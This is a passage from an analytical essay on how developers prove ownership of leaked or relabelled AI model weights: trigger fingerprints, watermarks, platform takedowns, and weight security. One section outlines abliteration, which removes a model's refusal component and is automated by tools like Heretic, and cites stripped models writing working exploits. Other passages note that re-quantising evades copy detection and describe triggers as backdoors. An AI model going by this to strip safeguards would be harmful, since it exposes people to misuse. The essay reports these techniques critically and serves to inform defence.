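A developer can test an online service without its permission, as long as the service answers prompts. The main practical difficulty is the number of services. If there are 200 candidates and none runs the model, a test with a 3% false positive rate would wrongly flag about six. A test that uses ten secret triggers and requires five matches would almost certainly flag none, but the developer should use fresh triggers for each service in case one recognises the prompts and shares them. That takes 2,000 triggers, and few methods other than the one by Nasery and colleagues can provide that many.

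The meaning of a match depends on whether the developer released the weights. If it never did, any service outside its small group of customers would need to explain how it got them. With an open-weight model, most hosts are doing what the licence allows. If the licence restricts only large hosts, as Moonshot's does for Kimi K3, the developer would also have to find out how much the host earns to show a breach.

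An owner cannot use the test on a company that uses a copy only internally, or on a person who runs one at home. Some services don't need testing because they advertise which model they offer. Featherless listed Miqu by name for more than two years after the leak.

### Persuading platforms

Platforms usually remove models for reasons that have little to do with who made them. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, that a user called Audnai had labelled "abliterated for offensive cyber". According to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the site's policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Another version of GLM-5.3 by the same user, without "for offensive cyber" in its name, was still there in November, although people had to accept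 conditions before downloading it. Audnai's "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1 was also still there. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left others.

Proof of origin would have made no difference here, because the uploader had named the original model in the title. The advertised purpose seems to have mattered instead.

Proof is more useful against a relabelled copy, particularly because a platform has the files and can run any test on them. Hugging Face's storage system already recognises identical blocks of data, so the company could in principle use it to catch exact copies of a leaked model. A copier could evade this check by quantising the weights again, and the platform would then need one of the weight tests. The platform would also need a reason to investigate, which takedown law provides when a developer sends a notice, even if the developer's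 copyright claim is uncertain.

Pressure from other businesses can be more effective than argument in getting models removed. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people because payment processors objected. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users then moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Each removal made the models a little harder to find, but they remained available elsewhere.

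Some sites are designed to make removal impossible. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* offers open models as torrents, with links that "can never be taken down". It also advertises checksums, short codes for checking that a file is an exact copy. Evidence of origin is also useful to people who want a leaked model. If a developer publishes a list of checksums to help platforms block its files, downloaders can use the same list to identify genuine copies.

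### Credit, payment and deterrence

Firms with customers, investors and a reputation are the most likely to respond to proof. Cursor, for example, acknowledged within hours that it had used Kimi. A developer needs better evidence when a firm fights the claim in court, as Yiruike did against Douyin. An anonymous uploader has no revenue to claim or reputation to protect, so even perfect proof gives the developer nothing to bargain with.

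Recipient marks might deter leaks by making people afraid of being traced, but only if the developer tells recipients that their copies are marked. Telling them also gives anyone planning a leak a reason to compare copies with another customer first, so the developer should disclose that the marks exist but not how they work.

In the best-known case, Miqu, a watermark did not stop a customer's employee from leaking the model, according to Mensch. It is not public whether the employee knew about the watermark, and nobody can count the leaks that watermarks have prevented. Watermarks probably deter companies more than their employees, because a customer that knows it will be blamed for a leak has a reason to restrict access to the files, even if some of its employees don't care.

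### What proof cannot do

No test of ownership can remove files from private disks. When Claude Code's source code leaked, the developer reacted at once, but people had copied the code to GitHub within hours, according to AkitaOnRails' *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026). Weights take longer to copy because they are larger, but once someone runs them offline, the developer cannot query them.

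Proof of ownership cannot restore a model's safeguards either. Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and anyone with the weights can undo that training. The most popular method, abliteration, comes from a 2024 paper by Andrew Arditi and colleagues, who found that a small part of a model's internal workings largely determines whether it refuses. Removing that part makes the model much more likely to comply, and free programs such as Heretic now automate the removal.

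Altered models of this kind have become very common. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) counted over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker reports more than 6,500 in July, but that figure also includes models tagged "uncensored" or "heretic", so the difference from May does not measure growth. Both sources count uploads, many of which are probably different sizes or formats of the same model.

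Many of the original models are capable enough for the removal of their safeguards to matter. Stokel-Walker cites Anthropic tests in which GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, a version without safeguards complied with every harmful request. Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, objects that removing refusals only "turns a model into an answering machine", and people do have harmless reasons for wanting one. But the security researcher Alan Woodward draws a fair distinction between criminals who can strip a model themselves and a website that offers stripped models to everybody.

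An embedded mark might survive abliteration, which changes the weights only slightly. An investigator could then show that an attacker had used GLM-5.3, but this would not identify the attacker among the very large number of people who had downloaded it.

### Preventing the leak instead

Measures taken before a leak can stop people from getting the files, which proof of ownership cannot do. The simplest is to give the files to fewer people. Mistral could have let its early customers use Miqu through an API, and Meta could have offered LLaMA to researchers the same way, as the two senators later suggested. Hosting a model also lets its developer end access when something goes wrong, as in the Claude Mythos Preview case that Quiroz-Gutierrez reported.

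Hosting a model instead of releasing its weights has drawbacks. Some customers can't send confidential data to another company, and researchers need the weights to study a model's internals. Hosting also leaves the weights as a single valuable target for thieves. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* argued that Mythos had significantly raised the incentive to steal Anthropic's weights.

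In 2024 the American research organisation RAND proposed five levels of security for weights, based on how strong an attacker a developer can resist. A developer at level 1 should be able to stop amateurs, and one at level 3 criminal gangs and most insiders. Level 5 is meant to withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Marking a model does not raise its developer's level, because a marked model is just as easy to steal as an unmarked one.

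Large models take a long time to move, which gives security staff a chance to notice a theft. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. If such a limit were 100 megabits per second, a model the size of Numbat would take about a week to copy at 4.5 bits per weight and 25 days at 16 bits. Quantised copies inside a company deserve at least as much protection as the originals, because they are quicker to steal and nearly as useful.

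A developer with a secret model will usually benefit more from spending money on security than on marks. Recipient marks are a sensible addition when several customers must have the files, because the developer's own security cannot control what those customers do.

### Is it worth marking an open model?

A developer that publishes its weights has given up secrecy, so none of those protections apply. Marking the weights is one of the few precautions left, and it can require few resources.

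The strongest reason to mark a model is to identify copies that a firm hosts without publishing the weights. A mark adds little when the relabelled weights are public, because anyone can compare them with the original using intrinsic tests. Those tests are much less reliable when only the model's answers are available, but a set of triggers can still give a clear result in ten queries. A developer like Moonshot, whose licence imposes requirements on large commercial hosts, might one day need such a result.

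But marks also have drawbacks. Some made models worse at mathematics or at writing French, and the damage did not always show up in average test scores. Somebody has to keep the triggers secret for years and record which ones they have already used. A trigger is also technically a backdoor, and people who choose open models so that they can inspect them may trust a developer less if they learn it has hidden one inside, even a harmless one.

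Embedded marks also have not settled any of the main disputes so far. A label exposed Composer 2, an accidental ability exposed Llama3-V, and Upstage defended Solar Open with its training records. This may only be because few developers use marks, but it shows that other evidence is often available.

A rough calculation helps to compare the two sides. A mark's expected return is

p × g × v

where p is the chance that a valuable host will conceal the model, g is how much the mark raises the chance of proving it, and v is what the developer would gain from proof. Suppose that p is 2%, g is 35 percentage points and v is a licence fee of $1 million. The mark is then worth about $7,000, which would not pay for many days of an engineer's time, let alone a loss of quality that every user notices. At $20 million, it is worth $140,000 and is easy to justify.

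These numbers are invented, but the result depends mainly on v, which is close to zero for many open models. Someone who releases a model under Apache 2.0 or MIT asks users to do little more than keep a notice. They can reasonably skip the mark and publish a dated hash of the weights, which takes almost no effort and leaves the model unchanged.
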